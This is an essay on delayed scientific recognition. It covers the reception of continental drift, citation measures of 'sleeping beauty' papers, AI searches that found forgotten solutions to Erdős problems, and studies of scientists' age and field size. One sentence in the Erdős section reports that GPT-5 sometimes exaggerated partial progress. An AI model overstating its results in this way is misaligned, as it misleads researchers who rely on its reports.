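The sociologist John Stewart compared geologists' careers with the attitudes to drift they had expressed up to the 1950s, and found that those with more publications were more negative. Those who knew the rocks of the southern hemisphere were more positive, as were those who had trained outside the earth sciences. Stewart thinks that prolific geologists had an "investment in orthodoxy" to protect, but he admits that his correlations could have other explanations. Geologists who had published more may also have known more facts that seemed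 to contradict Wegener.

In a 1988 study of when individual geologists accepted plate tectonics, Peter Messeri found that the older ones had adopted it sooner than the younger ones. This counts against the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that young scientists tend to produce new theories and older ones tend to resist them. Several participants in the drift debate adopted Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. *How does a new theory come to be accepted?* (Wray 2011) reviews evidence against his view of age and then examines plate tectonics in detail.

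The individual histories are mixed on whether age mattered. Vine was a student, but Hess was about 54 when he proposed sea-floor spreading, and Wilson was in his late fifties when he predicted how the fractures slip. James Gilluly, whose well-known textbook had rejected drift in 1959, wrote in 1971 that plate tectonics was about as well demonstrated as anything in geology. But Helmut Weissert, who was a student in Zurich in the late 1960s, told the European Geosciences Union that the professor of Alpine geology thought plate tectonics interesting but unworkable for the Alps, while younger staff were beginning to accept it.

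Stewart's and Messeri's findings are compatible. Stewart measured publications, not age, and he studied a period when the evidence for drift was weak. An established geologist may have had good reason to keep the orthodox view in 1935, but by 1967 the same standing made it safer to change sides in public.

### Premature or poorly supported?

Drift fits Stent's criterion only loosely. By 1931 Holmes had laid out fairly simple steps from accepted physics to moving continents. Rocks contain radioactive elements, which give off heat, and enough heat can make a layer convect and drag along whatever floats on it. But geologists still lacked an observation that would be very unlikely unless continents had moved. The same fossils fitted drift, sunken continents and vanished isthmuses, and a geologist who favoured one of these explanations could always adjust it to fit a little better. The mirrored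 magnetic stripes on the sea floor later provided the missing observation, because almost nothing except sea-floor spreading could explain them.

McKenzie gives a good reason why this evidence could not have come from land. Continental rocks bend and break over wide zones, which hides the simple motion of the plates, whereas the ocean floor stays rigid and preserves a clear record. Geologists in 1930 therefore had good reason to withhold belief, and they were right to reject the forces Wegener proposed. They had less reason to treat the question as closed. Contraction had failed and there was no independent evidence for the isthmuses, so American geologists should have regarded drift as one of several weak hypotheses, as their own method required. Wilson worked this way in the late 1950s and early 1960s, studying contraction, expansion and convection at the same time, and it led him towards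 plate tectonics.

Wegener's theory took about a decade to find readers, partly because of the First World War. An English translation of his book appeared in 1924, and by 1926 geologists in several countries were arguing about it. A connecting result took much longer, until Hess published in 1962. Holmes had supplied most of the reasoning thirty years earlier, so most of this wait was for ships and instruments. Verification overlapped with this wait, running from the magnetic work of the 1950s to the profiles and earthquake records of 1966. Nobody measured the plates' movement directly until the 1980s, and Le Pichon thinks geologists adopted the theory before anyone had demonstrated it.

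Geologists took most of the next five years to accept drift, after more than forty years in which argument had changed few minds. Du Toit's thorough 1937 synthesis had made little difference in North America, but a single magnetic profile helped to convert much of the profession. If geologists had been more open-minded, they might have taken the magnetic results of the 1950s seriously and accepted drift perhaps five or ten years sooner, but they probably could not have accepted it forty years sooner without the sea-floor surveys.

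Earth scientists absorbed plate tectonics unevenly. Le Grand's *Plate tectonics, terranes and continental geology* describes a December 1969 conference at Asilomar, California, as the turning point for geologists who worked on land. There Tanya Atwater, a graduate student, used the magnetic record of the Pacific floor to explain the San Andreas Fault, which some of her audience had studied all their lives. By the mid-1970s, some sixty years after Wegener's first papers, plate tectonics was the standard framework for most earth scientists. Geologists who tried to apply it to particular hills and outcrops often found it too simple, and in 1988 Peter Molnar, a specialist in how continents deform, still called it "an inadequate paradigm" for continents.

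## Papers that are cited only decades later

Researchers can use citation records to estimate roughly how often a result has to wait for recognition. The cases of Mendel, Avery and Wegener are too few for this, and they are famous because later scientists accepted their ideas. In the 1960s Eugene Garfield, an American information scientist, launched the Science Citation Index, which lists the later papers that cite each earlier one. Anyone could then count a paper's citations year by year and look for papers whose citations rose late. Researchers now call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it is rarely cited for many years and then cited heavily. The later paper that draws attention to it is called its "prince".

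### Counting the late starters

Garfield began writing about "delayed recognition" in 1980 and later tried to measure it. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2* (1990), he looked for papers with no more than 10 citations a year ten years after publication and at least ten times as many after twenty years. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers from 1945 to 1988 met both criteria.

The citation curves for Thomas Anderson's and Raymond Ahlquist's papers look much the same, but the two papers were neglected for different reasons. In 1951 Anderson described a way to dry specimens for the electron microscope without flattening them. Microscopists had seen his pictures at meetings, but few adopted the method until the 1960s, when the scanning electron microscope, which shows surfaces in relief, became practical. Ahlquist's 1948 paper proposed that adrenaline acts on two kinds of receptor. One journal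 rejected it, and Ahlquist said that another took it only because he was friends with an eminent physiologist. He thought the paper was neglected because it conflicted with ideas about adrenaline that went back to 1890. Only Ahlquist's case is close to the ones Stent had in mind. Anderson's colleagues understood his method and only lacked the instrument that would make it worth using.

Every paper in Garfield's sample had become famous, so the sample could not show how common delayed recognition is. In *Better late than never?* (2003), Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs followed all of the roughly 450,000 papers in the 1980 index for 21 years. They found 60 papers, about 0.013 per cent, that had at most one citation in the first three years but went on to collect at least 50, and at least ten times their journal's average. Papers that started slowly usually remained little cited. Of all the 1980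 papers, 25 per cent eventually passed 15 citations, compared with only 0.3 per cent of those with none in the first five years.

By then Garfield had become sceptical. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), he and Glänzel used these figures to argue that scientists cite nearly all significant research within three to five years. The argument is partly circular, because if citations are the test of significance, an important paper that nobody ever noticed cannot count as a counterexample.

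The Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan named these papers "sleeping beauties". In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) defined them by how long they sleep, how deeply they sleep, and how strongly they awaken. A paper in deep sleep receives at most one citation a year on average, and the strength of its awakening is the number of citations it receives in the four years after the sleep ends. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then received more than 20 citations in four. With looser limits, he could find 100 to 1,000 such papers a year, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The number of papers fell with roughly the 6.6th power of the citations received after waking, so about a hundred times fewer papers had 50 such citations than had 25.

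His most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans. Other physicists did not cite it for ten years, then cited it 64 times in four. A 1995 paper on string theory by Joseph Polchinski led to its rediscovery. The case fits Stent's criterion fairly well, because Romans's theory contained a constant that nobody could account for within string theory until Polchinski's work explained where it came from. But Polchinski had found the phenomenon independently, and a colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara. If researchers often rediscover a result before anyone finds the old paper, finding it affects who gets the credit more than it adds to scientific knowledge.

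### The beauty coefficient

All these counts depend on cut-offs that somebody has to choose. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided them with a single number, the beauty coefficient $B$. To compute it, plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual citations, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. $B$ is the sum of the results:

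$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)},\qquad \ell_t=c_0+\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $t_m$ is the peak year and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line.

A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 has a $B$ of 90. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps in years 0 to 9 are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Each is divided by 1, and they add up to 90. The gap in year 10 is zero. A paper whose citations rise by 2 a year, from 0 in year 0 to 20 in year 10, stays on the line and has a $B$ of 0. Because of the division, even a few early citations lower $B$ considerably. If the first paper had received 2 citations a year from year 1 to year 9, its $B$ would be 36 instead of 90.

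Ke and colleagues computed $B$ for 22 million papers in the sciences and social sciences, some more than a century old. The values ranged continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. The top 1 per cent began at about 33, so the invented paper with a $B$ of 90 would belong to it. The top thousand began at 318, and the highest value was 11,600. Chance does not explain the extremes. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations in a database of physics journals, keeping them in a possible order in time, no paper scored above 30, but a real paper in the same database scored 1,722.

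"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" (2015) concluded that sleeping beauties, papers whose recognition is long delayed, are not exceptional. This is compatible with Glänzel and Garfield's result, because it is very rare for a paper to go decades with few citations and then receive thousands, while milder delays are common. There is no natural place to draw a line between the two.

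Physics, chemistry and mathematics supplied many of the papers in the top 0.1 per cent, and journals that cover all of science, such as *Nature*, also ranked high. These shares are not adjusted for how much each field publishes, so larger fields have an advantage. About 80 per cent of the top thousand papers got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were oriented towards applications, according to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019). Both findings suggest that a neglected paper often begins to attract citations when people working on a different problem find a use for it.

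| Paper | Published | Awakened | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Wilson, confidence intervals for proportions | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

The awakening year in the table, which comes from Ke and colleagues, is the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line.

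### Graphite oxide and Einstein's paradox

In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a method for oxidising graphite with potassium permanganate in sulphuric acid. It took less than two hours and avoided the slow and sometimes explosive mixtures that chemists had used before, but for decades few people wanted graphite oxide. Then in 2004 physicists in Manchester used sticky tape to peel graphite down to graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick with remarkable electrical properties. Tape yields only tiny flakes, so chemists who wanted graphene by the gram went back to the 1958 method. Graphite oxide separates into single sheets in water, and removing most of the oxygen leaves something close to graphene. Stent's criterion does not fit this case. Any chemist in 1958 could have connected the method to accepted knowledge, but nobody had a use for large amounts of graphite oxide.

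In their paper, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered two particles that have interacted and then moved far apart. Quantum mechanics allows the particles to be so closely correlated that measuring the position of one reveals the position of the other, and measuring its momentum instead reveals the other's momentum. If measuring one particle cannot disturb the other, they argued, the distant particle must have had a definite position and momentum all along. Quantum mechanics never gives a particle both, so they concluded that the theory must be incomplete.

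Physicists noticed the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, and Niels Bohr replied to it the same year. But neither side could name an experiment whose result they would predict differently, so most physicists got on with other work, which is what Stent meant by a lack of appreciation. In 1964 John Bell made such an experiment possible by showing that if particles carry definite properties and cannot influence each other at a distance, there is a limit to how strongly measurements on them can be correlated. In the form that experimenters now use, a certain sum of correlations cannot exceed 2, whereas quantum mechanics allows it to reach $2\sqrt2$ (about 2.83). Experiments from the 1970s onward exceeded the limit.

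Stent's criterion therefore accounts for the wait until 1964, but Ke and colleagues date the awakening to 1994. The thirty years in between look more like the wait for graphene. In the early 1990s physicists had worked out how to use entanglement, the correlation within such pairs of particles, to share secret keys and to transfer a quantum state from one place to another. Einstein and his co-authors had hoped for a fuller theory without influences at a distance, and the experiments ruled out the kind they had in mind. Thousands of physicists now cite the paper for bringing entanglement to light, though they reject the conclusion its authors drew from it.

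### What citations miss

The paper at the top of the table is Herbert Freundlich's, from 1906. His equation for how much of a dissolved substance a solid takes up has been in chemistry textbooks for most of a century, but chemists used it without citing the paper until around 2002. They probably began citing it then because online archives made it easy to find and research on removing pollutants from water was booming. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases in which scientists absorb a result so fully that they stop naming its source. The paper's $B$ is therefore enormous even though its absorption lag was short.

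Karl Pearson, the biometrician who opposed the Mendelians, is a similar case. In a 1901 paper, he showed how to find the line or plane that passes closest to a cloud of points, which lets a researcher reduce many measurements to a few. Harold Hotelling developed the method again in 1933 and named it principal component analysis. Psychologists were using it on test scores long before citations to Pearson's paper began to rise sharply in 2002. Cheap computing and large datasets later spread the method to nearly every science, and some of the new users cited Pearson.

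People also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with what the papers claim. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of a karate club that split after a quarrel. The study went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. It became popular after Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his map of the members' friendships to test a method for finding groups in networks. Most people who cite the study today want the map and have no view on his theory of how groups break up.

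Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages is a problem, and a rough calculation shows that it can be serious. Suppose the scientific literature doubles every fifteen years, which is near the usual historical estimate, and a constant fraction of new papers cites a certain old article. If the article starts with one citation a year, after a century it will have about 100 a year and a beauty coefficient $B$ of about 366. That would put it among the top thousand sleeping beauties, even though the share of papers citing it never changed.

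Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, reduced the effect of the literature's growth by comparing papers from the same year and field. They mapped the links between research topics in 34 million papers and picked out those that joined two topics and so completed a loop of linked topics around an unexplored area. One example is Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper, which used DNA molecules to solve a computing problem. Such papers had 6.1 per cent fewer citations than others after five years but 31.4 per cent more after twenty, and they scored higher on a measure of delayed recognition. So opening a new area does seem to delay citations, and the literature's growth cannot explain the delay. The early shortfall is small, though, which suggests that a typical pioneering paper starts slowly but is not neglected for anything like the thirty-five years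 that Mendel's was.

Citation counts can be unreliable. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, asked whether recognition of Garfield's 1980 essay on delayed recognition had itself been delayed. On the day they searched, Scopus listed 45 citations of the essay, Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205. Excluding Garfield's own citations, they found only 10 in its first 25 years. They call the essay a clear sleeping beauty by van Raan's rules, but this is generous, because it woke with 20 citations in the four years from 2007, one fewer than the weakest awakening van Raan counted in 2004. In any case, the idea had spread without citations of the essay, and van Raan's own 2004 paper, for example, does not cite Garfield.

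A study of delayed recognition can include only papers that were eventually cited. Ke and colleagues excluded nearly 13 million of the 35 million papers in their database because nobody had cited them. Filippo Radicchi, one of the co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he would expect a paper with no citations after ten years never to be cited. Most of these uncited papers probably deserve to be ignored, but some may contain correct and useful results, and citation counts cannot be used to identify them.

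### Searching for results that already exist

*Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, in Works in Progress, points out that some papers go unnoticed because they appeared somewhere obscure and never reached the right readers. Better searching should help with those. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic demonstration in 1986. He noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Another group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in whom cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, tend to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and overreactive blood vessels. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

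Swanson's argument is a series of simple logical steps, which Stent said a premature discovery lacks. Both halves of the argument were already accepted, each in its own specialty, but nobody had read them together. Swanson did most of this work by hand, using ordinary database searches, and later helped write software that looked for similar pairs. The argument still had to be tested in a clinical trial, and a small one published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, but not in the others.

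Searches like Swanson's require two literatures to use the same words, and often they do not. Language models can search by meaning. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a 2025 collection of case studies, Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes giving GPT-5 a new theorem in geometry and asking for related work. One of its suggestions was a paper from 2000 on choosing between conflicting objectives. The paper looked irrelevant but contained nearly the same idea under another name, and he and his colleagues extended their theorem as a result.

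The most systematic test came from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of them in some 1,500 papers and many letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand and marks each as open or solved. "Open" often meant only that somebody had looked for a solution and not found one. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University gave GPT-5 a screenshot of one problem from the site in October 2025, and it returned a published solution on the first attempt. The problem came from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many to check by hand.

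Sawhney and Mark Sellke then had the model search the literature for solutions to every problem listed as open. They report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that it found full solutions to 10 problems and notable partial results on 10 more. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

The solutions had gone unnoticed for ordinary reasons. One problem was whether the region of the plane where a certain kind of polynomial has absolute value at most 1 must have a shadow no longer than 2 on some line. Christian Pommerenke had shown in 1961 that it need not, by giving a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. But he said so in a brief remark between two theorems, the main work was in an earlier paper in German, and the standard review of the 1961 paper did not mention the remark. The answer to another problem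 followed from a more general 1984 theorem, which was stated in different vocabulary and without mention of Erdős.

Sometimes GPT-5 also had to supply a step. Erdős had asked for a network that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour, yet in which any $m$ points include nearly $m/2$ with no links among them. A 1982 paper had constructed a network that needs infinitely many colours and in which any $m$ points include at least $(1-\varepsilon)m$ that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out, without being asked, that the larger group contains at least half of those points, which solves the problem for any fixed $\varepsilon$. None of these results was premature in Stent's sense, since a mathematician who saw the problem and the paper side by side could connect them in minutes.

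Such searches can still miss earlier results. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of an Erdős problem that he and a friend had obtained from a newer model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported the results of running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine forgotten ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. The split changes when somebody finds an older proof of a result that had been counted as new.

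Mathematicians keep a public record of AI's work on these problems, and its figures give some idea of how much published work has been forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* lists at least 57 results that AI obtained with little human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For at least 24 others, somebody found such work only afterwards. So nearly three in ten of these apparently new results had some precedent in print, and more precedents may turn up. The share is probably lower for famous problems, because experts know the literature on them well.

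Finding an old solution also does not mean mathematicians have absorbed it. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular. Few mathematicians had been waiting to build on the answers. The search does spare people wasted effort. As a student, Sawhney spent time on a problem that turned out to have been solved in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

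Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because a reader can check on the page whether an old theorem answers a question, whereas an old laboratory report may need a new experiment before anyone should rely on it. The search also started from a list of questions already written down. A similar search might have brought Mendel's paper to Darwin's attention, but it would not have helped Avery, because the leading geneticists already knew his result.

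## How long acceptance takes across whole fields

Sociologists, economists and information scientists have looked for patterns across whole fields because famous cases like Mendel's cannot show how long an ordinary result takes to gain acceptance. Most measure this lag indirectly, through things that should correlate with it, such as the ages of the scientists who change their minds or how soon a paper's citations rise.

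### Do opponents have to die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins because its opponents, rather than being convinced, "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". He was recalling arguments of the 1890s about the second law of thermodynamics. One of his opponents, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, also doubted that atoms exist, but in 1909 he announced that experiments had convinced him.

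In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues tested Planck's remark against the reception of Darwin's theory. They searched the writings of British scientists from 1859 to 1869 for signs that each had accepted the evolution of species. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, the sample was 78 scientists and age had no influence on acceptance. Other writers cite the study as confirming Planck, because the scientists who rejected evolution were about ten years older than those who accepted it.

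Both descriptions are too simple. About three quarters of the scientists came round within the decade, and age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who did. A ten-year gap is compatible with so weak an effect. If the scientists' ages had a standard deviation of 14 years, the correlation between age and rejection would be

$$r=\frac{10}{14}\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}\approx0.31,\qquad r^2\approx0.10$$

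The study's main weakness is that it covers only people who published their opinions. It also concerns evolution itself, which biologists accepted much sooner than Darwin's explanation of it by natural selection.

Other tests have given Planck little support. The early converts to Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory were middle-aged men who knew him well, and younger chemists accepted it faster than older ones only after 1785. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that chemists accepted the theory within years once Lavoisier had made it work, and that Joseph Priestley, who resisted it, was an exception. Messeri found that older geologists adopted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

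Retirement replaces scientists too slowly to explain the quick conversions. In a field of constant size where careers last forty years, one scientist in forty leaves each year. If nobody changed their mind and every newcomer accepted the theory, support would take 32 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Geologists changed over in about five years, during which retirement would have replaced only an eighth of them.

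Age seems to matter more for what scientists work on than for which results they accept. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya looked for new terms in biomedical papers and found, as Diverse Education reported, that early-career scientists were more likely to try newer ideas. A sixty-year-old scientist can believe a new result and still have a laboratory equipped for something else. Older scientists may therefore be slower to use a new result in their research, even when they accept it almost as soon as younger ones do.

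### After a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They used a program that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers. For comparison, they used 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They compared the change in the number of papers after each death with the change over the same years in the matching subfields.

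After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the scientist's subfield, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The absolute effect is small, about 0.4 extra papers a year in a subfield where non-collaborators had been publishing 3.3.

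Only three of the 452 eminent scientists had recently sat on a government grant panel and only three had edited a journal, so control of money and journals probably doesn't explain why rivals stayed out. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. This fits the finding that non-collaborators' output rose by 13 per cent after the more highly cited scientists died, but hardly at all after the others died.

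The paper supports a narrower claim than Planck's remark, though it is often cited as proof of it. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions with ideas from elsewhere, and showed no sign of overturning what was already accepted there. They also published no more in total than before, so they had moved from other topics. Most of the effect came from the scientists who died youngest, and the deaths of older ones changed little, which is the opposite of what Planck's remark suggests. The study covers only the life sciences, and it measures who enters a subfield, not how long any particular result takes to be accepted.

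### Ageing scientists and their references

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the papers they cited rose from eight years to twelve. Fields with more older scientists also took up new topics more slowly. The ageing tended to come before the slowdown, which suggests but does not prove that ageing contributes to it.

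In these figures, a researcher who begins in 1980 cites papers from 1972 on average, and in 2020 the same researcher cites papers from 2008. The average date moves forward 36 years in 40, so the figures do not show that older scientists stop learning. Cui and colleagues also found that scientists criticise other work more as they age, especially the work of younger people, but the study's program counted any citation that compares or contrasts two results as criticism.

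A larger version, which *Science* published in May 2026, covers 12.5 million scientists. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes its main finding: with age, scientists make more new links between existing ideas but produce less "disruptive" work. The disruption index behind this claim is

$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. The idea is that if a paper replaces earlier work, people stop citing the earlier work.

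Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 on the basis of just three later papers. When they reanalysed the study's own data by country, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with 57.5 and 56 per cent of their papers scoring above zero, against 26.9 per cent for China. These two countries are unlikely to lead the world in overturning theories, so the index probably measures something else, perhaps a habit of citing local work.

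Larrègue and Gingras are also right to doubt the policy evidence. The study attributed a shift towards older references in the United States to the end of compulsory retirement for professors in 1994, but the difference from Britain was about a third of a year and statistically significant in only two years.

The link with age may hold even if the index is flawed. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that several alternative measures also fall as careers lengthen, but warns that the index may mostly reflect how far papers generalise earlier work. Age may not be the cause, however. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), an analysis of 3 million scientists, reports that innovation declined among those who remained specialised but not among those who kept moving between fields. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), on the rise of deep learning,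 likewise puts more weight on the position and influence of established researchers than on their age.

### Papers that combine unusual sources

Novel papers might also wait because few readers are prepared for them. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 papers from 2001, using the journals in each paper's reference list as a rough guide to the knowledge it drew on. If a paper cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, the pair counted as new. Each new pair added to the score

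$$\text{Novelty}=\sum_{\text{new pairs}}\left(1-\cos_{ij}\right)$$

where $\cos_{ij}$ is near 1 if other papers usually cite journals $i$ and $j$ alongside the same third journals, and near 0 if they do not. A link between two distant fields therefore counts for more than a link between neighbours. Some 89 per cent of papers scored zero, and the top 1 per cent in each subject counted as highly novel.

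Wang and colleagues illustrate the score with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph brain tissue layer by layer. Nine of the 171 pairs of journals they cited were new, all linking a materials journal to biology. The method later became important for mapping the connections between neurons, but the paper did not reach the top 1 per cent by citations in biology until 2012.

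The large sample shows the same pattern. Over fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent, or roughly 1.6 papers in 100 instead of 1. In the first two years or so, they were less likely than other papers to be in that group. Highly novel papers were also more likely to end up among the least cited, so a slow start is not evidence that a paper has unrecognised merit.

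Highly novel papers gained recognition mainly from other fields. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 95 per cent higher, but within their own field they had no advantage even after fifteen years, and for the first seven they did worse. This part of the lag arises because the people who can use such a paper work in another specialty and take longer to come across it.

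It is less clear that anyone is biased against novelty. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17 per cent lower than those of comparable papers, and *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) reports, from about 700,000 publications, that journals take longer to process more novel work. But Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, whose data included rejected manuscripts, found in 2022 that *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals accepted manuscripts with unusual combinations of references more often than ordinary ones. Researchers may be sending their novel papers to less prominent journals in the first place.

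Scientists seem to prefer familiar ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers judged research ideas that language models had written for them. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, and novelty made little difference. But the study measured stated intentions, and people may treat an idea from a machine differently from a colleague's published result.

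The main weakness of Wang and colleagues' study is that it counted a new pair of cited journals only if another paper reused the pair within three years. This rule removes accidental pairings, but it also removes any combination that nobody followed up in that time. Mendel's paper would probably have scored zero. The study therefore measured delays only for papers whose approach somebody noticed fairly soon.

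### More papers, less change at the top

If limited reading time delays the acceptance of new ideas, the delay might be longer in fields that publish more papers. Chu and Evans (2021) tested this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 90 million papers in 241 fields. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field every year and calculated the correlation between each ranking and the next year's, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000.

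Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, that share was 16.7 per cent, and the share of the less-cited half had fallen from 44 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

Chu and Evans suggest two ways in which limited attention could keep new papers in large fields from becoming highly cited. First, readers with too many papers to study judge each one by its relation to papers everybody already knows, so authors learn to present their work as an extension of those papers. Second, new ideas compete with each other. An idea normally spreads as people find it in the references of what they read, but if many arrive at once, each reaches only a few readers before others displace it. Papers that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 per cent typically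 took nine years to do so in small fields but less than a year in the largest, where papers that didn't rise at once hardly ever reached the top.

Fields usually grow as they age, so age might explain the difference between small and large fields. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared years within the same subject and controlled for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would therefore add 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the raw figures, so most of the difference evidently has causes other than size.

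Their test that followed individual authors over their careers is more convincing. The same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to cite one of the most-cited papers when the field was ten times larger. The current size of the field mattered far more than its size when authors entered it. Veterans who had trained when the field was smaller changed their citation habits along with everyone else, so the effect doesn't depend on an older generation retiring.

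Rankings may also look more fixed in larger fields because random variation is proportionally smaller in large citation counts. Suppose two papers receive 10 and 12 citations in an average year. Chance alone will put them in the wrong order about one year in three. If the field grows a hundredfold and they receive 1,000 and 1,200, chance will almost never reverse them, even though readers behave exactly as before. This cannot explain why the share of citations going to the top papers grew, but it weakens the evidence from rankings.

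A stable list of most-cited papers also does not prove that new results are waiting to be accepted. Many of these papers describe standard methods, which researchers can keep citing even as their theories change. A blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, which spread quickly through very large fields.

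Evans has since studied how researchers' use of AI affects science. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes an analysis of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 per cent. Productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI, so AI may not account for all of the difference in output. But if limited attention does slow large fields, more papers from each scientist would slow them further.

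### Prizes and prescriptions

Nobel Prizes seem to be a convenient measure of acceptance, because a committee of specialists has to be confident that a discovery is right. The physicist Santo Fortunato and colleagues reported in 2014 that the share of physics prizes awarded more than twenty years after the discovery had risen from about 11 per cent before 1940 to 60 per cent since 1985. Over the same period, the share rose from 15 to 52 per cent in chemistry and from 24 to 45 per cent in medicine.

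Much of this increase in the time between a discovery and its Nobel Prize could come from a backlog. If a field makes two prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee honours one, by year 40 it will have reached only the discoveries of year 20, even if scientists accepted every discovery immediately. Sometimes the committee waits for experimental evidence. Peter Higgs and François Englert proposed their account of how particles get mass in 1964 and shared the prize in 2013, the year after physicists reported the particle it implies. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, by contrast, won in 1987 for superconductors they had found only the year before, which other laboratories could easily make. The figures also leave out discoverers who died before they could be honoured, since the committees do not give posthumous prizes.

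In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. The number comes from a paper of 2000 by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who added several estimates together. They allowed 1.4 years to submit, review and print a study. They then looked at nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for people with diabetes, and found that use had grown by about 3.2 percentage points a year after the main trial. On that basis half of eligible patients would receive a procedure after

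$$1.4+\frac{50}{3.2}\approx17\ \text{years}$$

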